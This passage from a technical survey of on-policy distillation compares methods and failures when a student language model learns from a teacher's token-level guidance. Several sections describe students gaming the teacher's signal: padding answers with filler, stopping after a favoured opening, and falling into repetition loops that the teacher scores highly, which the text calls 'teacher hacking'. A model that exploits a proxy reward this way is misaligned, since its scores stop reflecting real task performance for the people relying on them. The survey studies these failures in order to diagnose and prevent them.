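Their remedy, Lookahead Group Reward, rewards the student for writing text on which the teacher remains confident. At positions where the student is unsure, the method takes the student's eight most likely next tokens, adds each one separately to the text, and measures how confident the teacher is about the token that follows. Each candidate's bonus is the number of standard deviations by which this confidence is above or below the group's average. With three candidates that leave the teacher 90%, 60% and 60% confident, the bonuses are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Liu and colleagues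 prove that such differences can exist even where the teacher's next-token distribution is completely flat, but their proof constructs an example, which doesn't show how common the differences are.

Lookahead raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student by 2.57 points, from 45.8% to 48.4%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter student by 1.61 points, across five sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks. A public version of the larger student, trained without a teacher by checking its final answers, scored 50.2%, but its training data and computing budget were not matched to those of the other two students.

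The table shows the smaller student's average accuracy over three years of AIME for each maximum answer length allowed in training.

| Longest training answer (tokens) | Standard distillation | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| 9,000 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 39,000 | 35.1% | 39.3% |

Standard distillation improved a little up to 9,000 tokens, levelled off near 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. Lookahead hurt results at the shortest length and helped most at the longest, as one would expect if the teacher's guidance is worse late in an answer. But the drop at 39,000 is only about two points on 90 problems, so chance could account for some of it.

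### Shorter rollouts

If the teacher's guidance is worst near the end of the student's text, a simple remedy is to stop generating before that point. Distillation allows this because the teacher scores each token separately, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers needs an answer to check.

*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) begins with a toy problem in which a point moves across a plane. The teacher had learned to head for one target and the student for another. When the two directions differed by 30 or 45 degrees, both sequence-level and token-level distillation taught the student to reach the teacher's target. When they differed by 60 degrees or more, the student's later moves took it far from the teacher's usual path, where the teacher's guidance was poor. Sequence-level distillation used this poor guidance to update the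 early moves too, while token-level distillation remained stable.

To see how bad this can get, suppose the errors in the advantages are independent and the error at step $k$ has a standard deviation of $\delta k$. In the sequence-level version, the signal for the first move adds up the advantages of all $T$ steps, so its mean squared error is

$$\delta^2\sum_{k=1}^{T}k^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2T^3}{3}.$$

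For 50 steps this is about $43{,}000\,\delta^2$, compared with $\delta^2$ in the token-level version. This figure assumes that the noise grows steadily. An optimal teacher has no such noise, and sequence-level distillation succeeded with one. For language models, Liu and colleagues tried giving each token partial credit for later ones, but this never did better than the token-level version.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues then tested shorter rollouts on language models with 1.5 billion parameters. The full rollout limit was 15,360 tokens. The progressive version started with a low limit and raised it during training, while the truncated versions kept the limit at a fixed share of the full length. The table gives the training time and the average accuracy on three mathematics tests, where every student could write full-length answers.

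| Training rollouts | First student | Time | Second student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.8% | 29.7 h | 73.0% | 39.6 h |
| Progressive | 55.1% | 10.1 h | 73.5% | 10.0 h |
| First 50% | 55.1% | 18.1 h | 73.7% | 20.0 h |
| First 25% | 55.0% | 10.2 h | 73.9% | 10.4 h |
| First 10% | 53.3% | 5.3 h | 74.1% | 5.2 h |

Shortening the rollouts mainly saves time. Training on full rollouts reduced the students' accuracy little or not at all, so the later tokens seem to have been mostly useless rather than harmful when combined with the earlier ones. But when a student trained on only a single tenth of each answer, early and middle tenths worked best, and late ones could leave it worse than before training.

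Li and colleagues used the first student-teacher pair in the table and got the best results with limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. Accuracy levelled off or declined with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. In the 15,000-token runs, the student's predictions first became erratic at the end of its answers, and this spread towards the beginning as training went on.

A student can learn a way of reasoning from the opening of an answer because the same habits continue throughout, but it may not learn skills that are needed only later. In a second navigation task, the student had to get round an obstacle before reaching the target. Training on full or progressive rollouts gave a 100% success rate, and training on the first quarter of each rollout gave 93%. Training on the first fifth gave 0%, because the student set off in the right direction but never learned to pass the obstacle. Truncation would probably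 also fail for a coding agent whose hardest step is repairing a program it wrote earlier.

### When a stronger teacher guides worse

A teacher can also give poor guidance from the first tokens, before the student has had time to drift. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers for a student with 1.7 billion parameters that had not yet gone through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The two best teachers had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and both had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The larger teacher averaged 65.4% over seven tests and the smaller one 50.2%, but the student learned more from the smaller one.

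They explain this with a measure called *informativeness*. Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage per token in an answer. Then

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}[\bar A \mid \text{correct answer}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar A \mid \text{wrong answer}].$$

If $\mathcal I$ is negative, the teacher scores the student's wrong answers higher than its correct ones. With the larger teacher, $\mathcal I$ stayed negative throughout training. With the smaller teacher, $\mathcal I$ started negative but rose above zero, and the student's accuracy then climbed.

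It is less clear how much worse the larger teacher was. The paper says a student's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2% under that teacher, but its results table gives 9.4% for standard distillation and 13.5% for a modified version. The student averaged 26.7% over all seven tests with the larger teacher and 28.1% with the smaller one. When the student had already been through post-training, it scored about one point higher with the larger teacher on the four tests reported. A difference in style between a base model and a heavily trained teacher may therefore matter more than the teacher's size.

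Wang, Wang and colleagues also found that students could raise their average advantage by changing the length of their answers. Suppose a wrong answer has 100 tokens with an average advantage of −0.5. Adding 900 filler tokens with an advantage of zero brings the average to −0.05, although the answer is no better. A student can also stop after an opening that the teacher scores highly, without attempting the problem.

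They tried two ways of limiting the influence of extreme advantages. *Clipping* cuts off every value beyond fixed limits. *Log compression* replaces $A$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\log(1+|A|),$$

which hardly changes small values but shrinks large ones. If the limits are ±2, clipping turns advantages of −5 and −10 into −2, so the difference between them disappears. Log compression turns them into −1.79 and −2.40, which keeps their order. With the smaller teacher, log compression raised the base student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%, while clipping raised it to 28.6%. With the larger teacher, clipping raised it from 26.7% to 28.1%, and log compression made almost no difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's extreme values were mostly misleading, so that it was better to discard their order. Neither method can turn a negative advantage into a positive one,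 so a teacher that prefers the wrong token still pushes the student towards it, only less hard.

Li and colleagues think it matters more whether the two models reason in similar ways. They measure this by the overlap between the teacher's 16 most likely next tokens and the student's. When they distilled two teachers with similar test scores into the same base model, it improved more with the teacher that had the higher initial overlap. In another successful run, the overlap rose from 72% to 91% during training, whereas in failed runs it barely changed. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation raised the overlap and the final accuracy.

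Distillation can fail even when the teacher and student reason similarly, because the teacher must also have knowledge that the student lacks. Li and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost all of its gains. They then used a teacher with 7 billion parameters from the same family as that earlier version. This teacher scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student fell to about the same level as in the first experiment. The student learned the teacher's typical behaviour, and the teacher's higher score made no visible difference.

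One measurement by Li and colleagues is hard to reconcile with informativeness as the main explanation. They compared a teacher that improved a student with one that failed to improve the same student, and checked how often each gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher average advantage than a randomly chosen wrong one. The successful teacher did so 73% of the time and the failed one 75%. A teacher can therefore rank whole answers well and still not help. Li and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that such a teacher's signals at different tokens pull the student's parameters in conflicting directions. Negative informativeness is still a good reason to distrust a teacher, but a teacher with positive informativeness may not help the student.

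### What confidence can show

Falling confidence is a convenient warning sign because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and it carries some information. Wang, Luo and colleagues tracked how spread out their teacher's predictions were, using a running average from the start of each answer. The averages for right and wrong answers were nearly the same early on, but later the teacher was less certain on the wrong ones.

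But a teacher continuing from a mistake can be both confident and wrong. In the earlier example about the order of 3 modulo 1000, it favoured the wrong digit even more than the student did. In the experiment with the 85 solutions, it often ended at the student's own wrong answer, whereas a teacher that was only uncertain would have given more varied answers. The same teacher could often identify the mistakes when asked to look for them. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, even though it did badly at continuing from them.

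The theory behind lookahead also supports only half of what it needs. Liu and colleagues assume that the teacher's predictions change smoothly as the text moves away from what it knows, and they derive

$$\text{loss of confidence} \;\le\; \beta \times \text{distance from familiar text},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. A large loss of confidence therefore means that the text is far from familiar. They conclude that higher confidence means the text is closer, but this does not follow, because the inequality allows a teacher to be fully confident at any distance.

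Their own experiments show how fragile the signal is. They describe the teacher's top probability as nearly interchangeable with its entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are. When they based the bonus on entropy instead, the smaller student averaged 32.5% on the three AIME tests, compared with 38.8% for top probability and 37.2% for no bonus. When they kept top probability but made the bonus ten times as large, the average fell to 31.8%. The student had begun to write repetitive text, which made the teacher very confident about the next token but did not help solve the problem.

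## Can a student match its teacher better while getting worse?

Gao and colleagues found that a policy's proxy score can keep rising after its gold score has started to fall. Something similar can happen in distillation, where the proxy is how closely the student matches the teacher. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this *teacher hacking* and define it as a training run in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the true distribution of answers.

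A student can move closer to its teacher while moving further from the truth, as an invented example with a single word shows. The correct probability of the word is 50%, the teacher gives it 70%, and the student starts at 30%. As the student rises to 50%, its forward KL from the teacher falls from 0.34 to 0.08, and its KL from the truth falls from 0.09 to zero. As it rises from 50% to 70%, its KL from the teacher falls to zero, but its KL from the truth climbs back to 0.09.

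A student that matches its teacher perfectly has the same distribution, so it is exactly as wrong as the teacher. Any student that does worse than its teacher must still differ from it somewhere.

### Fixed text and fresh text

Tiapkin and colleagues needed a true distribution that they could measure, so they used a third model, Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters), as an oracle to define it, much as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. The oracle wrote summaries for 25,000 prompts from XSum, a collection of news articles. The researchers fine-tuned both the teacher (T5-large, 800 million parameters) and the student (T5-base, 250 million) on these summaries. The teacher then wrote one summary for each of 200,000 prompts, and the student trained for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data) on the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position in those summaries. Throughout,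 the researchers measured the student's distance to the teacher and to the oracle on held-out prompts.

The student's distance to the teacher kept falling, while its distance to the oracle fell and then rose, so plotting one against the other gives a U-shaped curve. The distance to the oracle also rose on fixed data when Tiapkin and colleagues changed the loss to reverse KL, and when they changed the task to translation or instruction following.

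Both distances fell throughout training when the teacher wrote new summaries for every batch, and when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities. Training on the fixed summaries for only one to three epochs also avoided the problem.

The teacher's mistakes alone cannot explain this pattern, because the students trained on fresh text learned from the same teacher and matched it more closely on held-out prompts, yet ended up closer to the oracle. The fixed-data student probably learned peculiarities of summaries it had seen dozens of times. Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting because the student was still getting closer to the teacher on prompts it had never seen. The difference can be small, though. When they distilled the same teacher into a 77-million-parameter student, its distance to the teacher rose slightly, which they call ordinary overfitting.

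Prompt variety also mattered. Using only a half or a fifth of the prompts, with two or five summaries for each to keep the total at 200,000, hardly changed the distance to the teacher but increased the distance to the oracle. The same happened with instruction following, though not with translation. Enlarging the dataset by generating two or three summaries for every prompt reduced both distances. Mixing in fresh text also helped. When the student generated 10% of the batches, the distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem disappeared.

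A developer has no oracle, so it would help to detect the problem from the teacher alone. With fresh text, the student's distance to the teacher followed a power law, falling by the same proportion with each doubling of training time, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With fixed text, the distance departed from that line when teacher hacking occurred. This warning sign can miss the problem, because using fewer prompts made the student worse without much change in its distance to the teacher.

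### A collapse on fresh text

Cui and colleagues found a case where on-policy distillation was not safe, although the results above suggest that training on fresh student text makes it so. They distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been instruction-tuned, using the student's own answers to mathematics problems. For comparison, they distilled JustRL-1.5B into the model it had been trained from with reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 100 rounds of 256 answers. The table gives the results on three years of AIME problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer for the first pair and 16,384 for the second.

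| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Reached the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
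| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |

The Qwen3 student's accuracy rose, so it did not get worse by that measure. But after training it almost never finished its answers, though the teacher and the untrained student had no trouble finishing theirs. This failure was not visible in the training curves, where the loss and the average advantage settled as smoothly as in the successful run.

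Accuracy can also fall. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) tracked three other pairs of models in which accuracy improved at first. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all of the students' answers reached the length limit, the share with heavy repetition jumped from near zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Cui and colleagues explain the collapse by treating the teacher as an implicit reward model. To see what it rewarded, they sorted answers the student had written before training into ten groups by average teacher advantage. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, answers in the higher-scoring groups tended to be shorter and were more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, they were more often overlong and repetitive. One answer in the top group consisted almost entirely of "T 10", repeated more than 2,000 times. Qwen3 teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters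 showed a similar pattern.

Almost none of the answers in the top group were correct, but this is weak evidence about the teacher's judgement of mathematics because the student had solved only 0.2% of the problems. That may be why the finding does not contradict Li and colleagues, whose failed teacher still scored correct answers above wrong ones about three-quarters of the time. A teacher can rank most answers sensibly and still give its highest scores to a few looping ones.

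The student followed these scores closely. Cui and colleagues compared the old answers that the teacher had scored in the top 10% with those it had scored in the bottom 10%. Training widened the gap between the student's log-probabilities for the two groups by about 26, compared with 0.07 in the successful run.

### How a loop earns reward

A teacher almost never writes loops because it rarely starts them, but it can still give them high scores. Once the student has started a loop, the advantage depends on how likely the teacher is to continue it, and after several repetitions the next token is very easy to predict.

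Suppose the teacher gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.90. The advantage is

$$A = \log\frac{0.99}{0.90} \approx +0.095,$$

and the student earns about this much for every token while it stays in the loop. All other tokens together have a probability of 0.01 under the teacher and 0.10 under the student, so a typical way out has an advantage of $\log(0.01/0.10) \approx -2.30$. Training therefore makes the student repeat more and escape less. At 0.90 a loop lasts ten tokens on average, and at 0.99 it lasts 100. If the teacher's probability climbs to 0.9999 as the repetitions add up, a student that matches it will stay in the loop for 10,000 tokens on average, which is beyond the limit of 8,192.

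The reward disappears once the student's probability reaches the teacher's, so nothing in the signal pushes the student out of the loop. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the two models agree inside loops. They varied the number of repetitions in loops that a student had produced and found that 16 repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When they let the teacher continue from such loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. During distillation, the share of the student's answers that contained loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

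Luo, Chuang and colleagues found that repeated tokens had larger advantages than other tokens throughout training, but at first there were too few of them to matter. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest. As the student's text became more repetitive, more of its training was on repetition, which made the text more repetitive still.

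A student can therefore be close to its teacher at nearly every token and still behave very differently over a whole answer. Suppose it falls into a loop in 38% of its answers and the teacher does so in one in a million. The reverse KL for that one choice is

$$0.38\log\frac{0.38}{0.000001} + 0.62\log\frac{0.62}{0.999999} \approx 4.6.$$

Spread over 8,000 tokens, this is less than 0.0006 per token, which would hardly show on a training curve. Averaging also weakens the correction. Cui and colleagues' training program averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so the step that started the loop has one eighth as much weight in an 8,000-token answer as in a 1,000-token answer.

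### Masking and warm-up

If the teacher rewards bad answers, one remedy is to stop training on them. Cui and colleagues repeated the failed run but masked every answer that reached the length limit, excluding it from the update. The student at first followed the same course as in the original run, but it recovered as the long answers accumulated, while the original run stayed collapsed. Average accuracy over four competition tests was 13.2% with masking, compared with 10.2% without it and 1.4% before training, even though only about a tenth of the sampled answers still contributed to the updates. With the two larger teachers, masking added 0.5 and 2.6 points.

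The other remedy was a supervised warm-up. The researchers kept the teacher and the training procedure but started from the student that Li and colleagues had already fine-tuned on a teacher's answers. This student rarely wrote loops, so the teacher had few to reward, and the collapse never began. Its average accuracy reached 16.4%. Some of that lead comes from starting with a better student, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much the collapse had lowered accuracy.

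Both cases used the same teacher, with the same faults, but they differed in how much of the student's bad text entered training.

### Two ways to say stop

Another explanation for at least part of the collapse is that the student and teacher use different special tokens to end an answer, which has nothing to do with how well the teacher judges mathematics. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, studied the same two Qwen3 models and found that the base student usually writes a token marking the end of a document, whereas the teacher prefers one marking the end of a turn in a conversation. The student gives the teacher's token a probability of about $10^{-11}$, so it almost never writes that token.

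Suppose the student has finished an answer and gives its own stop marker a probability of 80%. The teacher is also likely to stop, but it gives its own marker 95% and the student's marker only 1%. If the student stops, the advantage is $\log(0.01/0.80) \approx -4.38$, so training discourages it from stopping. If the program counted both markers as the same action, the advantage would be $\log(0.96/0.80) \approx +0.18$.

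In the experiment, standard distillation reduced the student's probability of writing its usual end-of-answer marker from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Counting the two markers as one action brought the length of the student's answers close to the teacher's. Only allowing either marker to end an answer made almost no difference, because the training signal still penalised the one the student used. Counting the markers as one action also shortened answers in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although the Llama student's answers were still much longer than the teacher's.

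Cui and colleagues do not report such a correction, so mismatched markers may account for much of the 99.4%. Mismatched markers are less likely to explain why loops scored so well before training, since one penalised token barely changes the average over a thousand-token answer. The recovery under masking is also hard to explain this way, because the answers that remained in training had ended and so still contained the penalised marker.

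The markers do not explain every collapse either. Yang, Yu and colleagues corrected the mismatch in a fourth family of models, K2-Horizon, but the student's answers still grew to the length limit late in training. The researchers did not determine the cause.

The size and number of updates may also matter. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports on students trained on 128 rollouts. When the rollouts were split into 16 updates of eight, 38 to 46 of 64 test answers reached the length limit, compared with three before training. With four updates of 32, the answers grew longer but still ended. These students only narrowly avoided the failure, since they reached the limit on most questions when run at full numerical precision. Inserting a paragraph by the teacher into each rollout did not prevent the failure.

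### Why fresh text helped in one study and not the other

Tiapkin and colleagues fixed the problem with fresh text, but Cui and colleagues' student collapsed on fresh text. The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Tiapkin and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | Fine-tuned on the oracle's answers, as was the teacher | Base model, no fine-tuning |
| Models | T5, student of 250 million parameters | Qwen3, student of 1.7 billion |
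| Loss | Mainly forward KL, over the whole vocabulary | Reverse KL, estimated from the token the student wrote |
| Task | Mainly news summaries | Competition mathematics, up to 8,192 tokens |
| Measure | Distance to an oracle, over whole answers | Accuracy, length and repetition |

The best-supported explanation for the collapse is the state of the student when distillation begins, because the warm-up experiment changed little else and the collapse did not occur. Tiapkin and colleagues had in effect warmed up both of their models on the same source, which would also have taught them to end their answers in the same way. The K2-Horizon results also support this explanation, since students taken from later stages of that model's training did not show the severe failure. But a warm-up does not always prevent collapse, since Luo, Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned their students on 33,000 worked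 solutions before distillation and those students still collapsed.

The direction of the KL divergence cannot be the whole explanation, because Tiapkin and colleagues also tried reverse KL and saw no teacher hacking on fresh text. The direction could still matter when the student almost never does something that the teacher does all the time. Under forward KL, the push on a token's logit is $q(v) - p(v)$, the teacher's probability minus the student's. In the example of the two end markers, the upward push on the teacher's marker would be 0.95 from the start. Under reverse KL, the push is multiplied by the student's probability of $10^{-11}$, which makes it less than a billionth, even if the program sums over the whole vocabulary.

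Yu, Yu and colleagues have evidence that this matters in practice. They distilled Qwen3-8B into the same base student that Cui and colleagues used. After standard distillation, the student averaged 6.9% accuracy on nine mathematics tests, and its answers averaged about 22,400 tokens. They then trained the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the positions where the student gave those tokens too little probability. Accuracy rose to 18.3%, and the average answer length fell to 13,900 tokens.

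Similar failures in Llama, Gemma and K2-Horizon make a peculiarity of Qwen3 an unlikely explanation. *SimpleOPD* (2026) also reports growing length, truncation and repetition, along with falling scores, in a larger student, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. However, all of these models are much more recent than T5, and neither study tried its method on the other's models. Answer length is also confounded with model family. A summary may end before a repetitive loop can improve the student's match to its teacher, but neither experiment varied answer length.

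The T5 students probably weren't looping unnoticed. Forward KL to the oracle might have missed loops, because the oracle's own text presumably contains few. But reverse KL adds up the mismatch over the student's whole answer, so it would fully count the step into a loop, and it fell steadily on fresh text in the runs that used it. Cui and colleagues had no oracle, so they could not test whether their student met Tiapkin and colleagues' definition of teacher hacking.

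The two failures probably have different causes, which would explain why opposite remedies worked. A student that sees the same summaries 50 times needs more variety, and Tiapkin and colleagues improved training on a fixed dataset by adding text from the student. When a student writes loops and trains on them, the text is already fresh but its quality is poor. Luo, Chuang and colleagues improved this kind of on-policy training by adding a fixed dataset. Pairing each prompt with a complete worked solution, on top of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, raised average accuracy from 29.7% to 35.7%.

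Text newly generated by the teacher would meet both needs, since it is varied and seldom contains loops. In Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments, both this text and text generated by the student prevented teacher hacking. But training on the teacher's text doesn't teach the student to continue from its own mistakes.

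## How much does wrong guidance harm a student?

A teacher that rewards loops can ruin a student. Most distillation runs do not collapse, though, and in those it is less clear how much the teacher's mistakes matter. One test is to remove the rollouts where the teacher's guidance looks wrong and see whether the student ends up better. Of two papers from August 2026 that did this, one found no difference and the other found a gain of about five percentage points.

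### Noise on the final answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, judged the teacher's guidance on the tokens of the student's final answer, since a verifier can check those. They call the guidance *noisy* when the teacher advantage is negative on a correct answer or positive on a wrong one. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they sampled one correct and one wrong rollout from the student, Qwen3-1.7B.

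With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the guidance was noisy on 20.4% of correct answers and 40.8% of wrong ones, or 30.6% overall. The overall rate was 34.7% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

The last figure looks worse than it is because it counts only the signs of the advantages. The largest teacher gave negative advantages to 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones. In a sample that is half correct, any teacher that always gives a negative advantage has a noise rate of exactly 50%. Such a teacher could still guide the student well if its advantages were more negative on wrong answers than on correct ones, because the average push on a token depends on how that token's advantage compares with those of the student's other choices.

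Ding and Zhang then trained the student in three ways: on all rollouts, only on the noisy ones, and only on the clean ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved at about the same rate in all three runs and levelled off at about the same value.

### Conflict over the whole answer

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, judge the whole rollout instead of its last few tokens. Let $G$ be the average teacher advantage over all the tokens in a rollout, and let $R$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Their method keeps a rollout for training only if

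$$(2R-1)\,G \ge 0,$$

which means that a correct answer needs a positive or zero average and a wrong answer a negative or zero one. The method changes nothing else. An invented batch of four rollouts shows the effect.

| Rollout | Final answer | Tokens | Average advantage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1,000 | +0.02 | Keep |
| 2 | Correct | 1,000 | −0.05 | Drop |
| 3 | Wrong | 2,000 | +0.01 | Drop |
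| 4 | Wrong | 2,000 | −0.08 | Keep |

Without the filter, the advantages on the two correct answers add up to $20 - 50 = -30$, so the net signal works against correct answers. With the filter, the sum is +20. The filter also halves the number of tokens, and because the loss is averaged over the remaining tokens, each one counts twice as much.

Gan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning. Over seven mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 40.68% with standard distillation and 45.88% with the filter. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the average rose from 44.34% to 49.43%. The filter also added 4.9 points in a second family of models and 3.9 points on programming tests. It needed almost no extra computation, because the teacher's probabilities were already available and the problems had known answers.

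In the run with the larger student, at least 88% of the rollouts the filter dropped were correct and at least 88% of those it kept were wrong, which is not quite what its description suggests. The filter dropped 48.63% of rollouts on average, while 94.25% of all rollouts had a negative average advantage. So at most 5.75% of rollouts can have been wrong answers with a positive average, and the rest of those dropped, at least 42.9% of the total, must have been correct answers with a negative average.

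This happens because the average advantage is normally negative. At any prefix, the expected advantage of the student's next token is minus the reverse KL, so it can never be positive. A correct answer with a slightly negative average may therefore be typical of the teacher's own outputs. In practice, the filter mostly stops the teacher from correcting answers that were already right.

### What could reconcile the two results

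Gan and colleagues also ran their filter in reverse, training the 8-billion-parameter student only on the rollouts that the method would normally drop. The student averaged 43.41%, compared with 44.34% for standard distillation and 26.30% before training, so rollouts that the filter treats as misleading produced about 95% of the usual gain. Ding and Zhang also found that a student can learn nearly as much from such rollouts as from the full set. The papers disagree only on whether removing them helps.

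Part of the explanation may be the unit that each paper judges. Ding and Zhang call a rollout noisy if it has the wrong sign on its final answer, but that answer is only a tiny share of the text. In a related experiment, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found that the answer made up 0.7% of the tokens in text problems and 2.3% in problems with images. If the teacher's guidance on the remaining tokens is equally good in noisy and clean rollouts, sorting by the answer is almost the same as sorting at random, and all three runs should look alike.

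The experiment by Radevski and colleagues supports this. Their teacher was a copy of the student that could also see a solution written by a stronger model. When that solution ended in a wrong answer, the student gained 1.95 points on text problems, the same as with a correct solution, and 2.98 points on problems with images, compared with 3.69 with a correct solution. They also measured how similar the teacher's pushes on the student were at each token when it saw different solutions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On problems with images, two correct solutions to the same problem scored 0.77, a correct and a wrong one scored 0.72, and solutions to different problems scored 0.34. Most of a wrong solution therefore gave much the same guidance as a correct one.

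However, their wrong solutions were probably close to correct, because the stronger model had solved each of those problems at least once. The student also reached the length limit before stating an answer in 69% of its rollouts, so the wrong endings had little chance to harm it.

The two tests also differ in precision. Ding and Zhang compared their runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with four answers to each. A score of about 35% on 120 answers has a standard error of up to 4 points, so they could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Gan and colleagues report. But the evidence for that gain also has a weakness. Dropping only the correct answers with negative averages added 1.0 point, and dropping only the wrong answers with positive averages added 1.5, yet dropping both added 5.1. Gan and colleagues give a single score for each variant, so it is hard to tell whether the two steps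 reinforce each other or the scores vary a good deal from run to run.

The students also differed in their prior training. Ding and Zhang used Qwen3-1.7B, a finished model that can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which they switched off. The model averaged 9.6% on three competition tests with thinking off and 35.2% with it on. During distillation its answers grew several times longer. If much of the improvement came from restoring a way of reasoning the student already had, the exact content of the guidance may not have mattered much. Gan and colleagues started from base models for their main results, which may have had more to learn from the teacher. Their teacher also came from the same base model as the larger student, so its disagreements with that student may have had less to do with style.

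Finally, the filter uses information about which answers are correct, which standard distillation does not. After filtering, every remaining correct rollout has an average of zero or more, and every remaining wrong one has an average of zero or less. At the level of whole answers, the signal now points the same way as reinforcement learning on final answers, while the teacher determines how credit is divided among tokens. The gain may come from this added information as much as from the removal of bad guidance. Ding and Zhang also used a verifier to sort their rollouts, but they matched the sign to the outcome only on the answer tokens.

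This may also be why training mostly on wrong answers helped in one study and not in another. The filter used by Gan and colleagues would have removed wrong answers that the teacher favoured. Yang, Zhang and colleagues kept all of their student's wrong answers, including any that the teacher favoured, and their student moved closer to its teacher without improving.

### The missing control

Neither paper compares its filter with one that drops the same number of rollouts at random. This comparison matters because dropping rollouts in itself changes how much each remaining token counts, and can change the balance of easy and hard problems. *Filter, Then Reweight* (2026) drops the rollouts to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability. Its average score was 60.8% with 20% of rollouts dropped, but between 58.1% and 58.8% with 10%, 30% or 40% dropped. A difference of two or three points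 can therefore come from the amount removed, or from chance.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) used random filtering as a control in preference training, at rates from 5% to 40%. It found that dropping more pairs at random brought no benefit comparable to choosing pairs by their estimated value.

A fairer control for Gan and colleagues' filter would drop the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong ones as the filter does, but choose them at random within each group. Dropping answers at random from the whole set would not be enough, because the filter also changes the mix of correct and wrong answers. If this control did as well as the filter, the teacher's agreement with the outcome would be irrelevant. Testing both papers' definitions of bad guidance on the same student and teacher, with several training runs each, would then show whether the unit of judgement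 explains the conflict.

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test. Its method keeps every rollout but gives more weight to tokens on which the sign of the advantage matches the outcome. Over three training runs, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on seven tests from 42.7% to 46.2%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Xu, Su and colleagues then repeated the training with the labels "correct" and "wrong" shuffled among the rollouts, and again with the matching rule reversed. The table gives the average on the three tests these comparisons used.

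| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Standard distillation (mean of three runs) | 42.6% |
| Reweighting with true labels | 45.8% |
| Reweighting with shuffled labels | 44.1% |
| Reweighting with the rule reversed | 41.9% |

Shuffling the labels removed about half of the gain. Knowing which answers were correct therefore seems to help, but some of the benefit came from the reweighting itself. Each variant ran only once, so these proportions are rough. Reversing the rule to favour guidance that contradicted the outcome left the student only slightly below standard distillation.

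Outcome-based selection does not always help. Xu and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that compare the sign of each token's advantage with the outcome. OPDVR averaged 45.0%, but SG-OPD averaged 41.7%, a point below standard distillation. Filtering can also waste data. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) trained a student to translate English descriptions into formal statements about hardware. When training kept only the translations that a checker accepted as equivalent, the success rate was 71.5% with the fewest rollouts and 78.5% with the most. Without a filter, the rate stayed near 78% in every setting.

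### Can a student improve without a teacher?

Ding and Zhang go further and suggest that the teacher may not be needed. They found that 51.7% of the advantages were smaller than 0.0001 in size, mostly on tokens the student had been almost certain to write. Training on such tokens had no visible effect, even with random advantages. Training on only the least likely fifth of the student's tokens worked as well as training on all of them.

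They then removed the teacher and gave every token in that least likely fifth the same advantage of −0.5. The student improved steadily, about as much as it did with standard distillation. With a fixed advantage of +0.2, its answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps and turned into seemingly random text.

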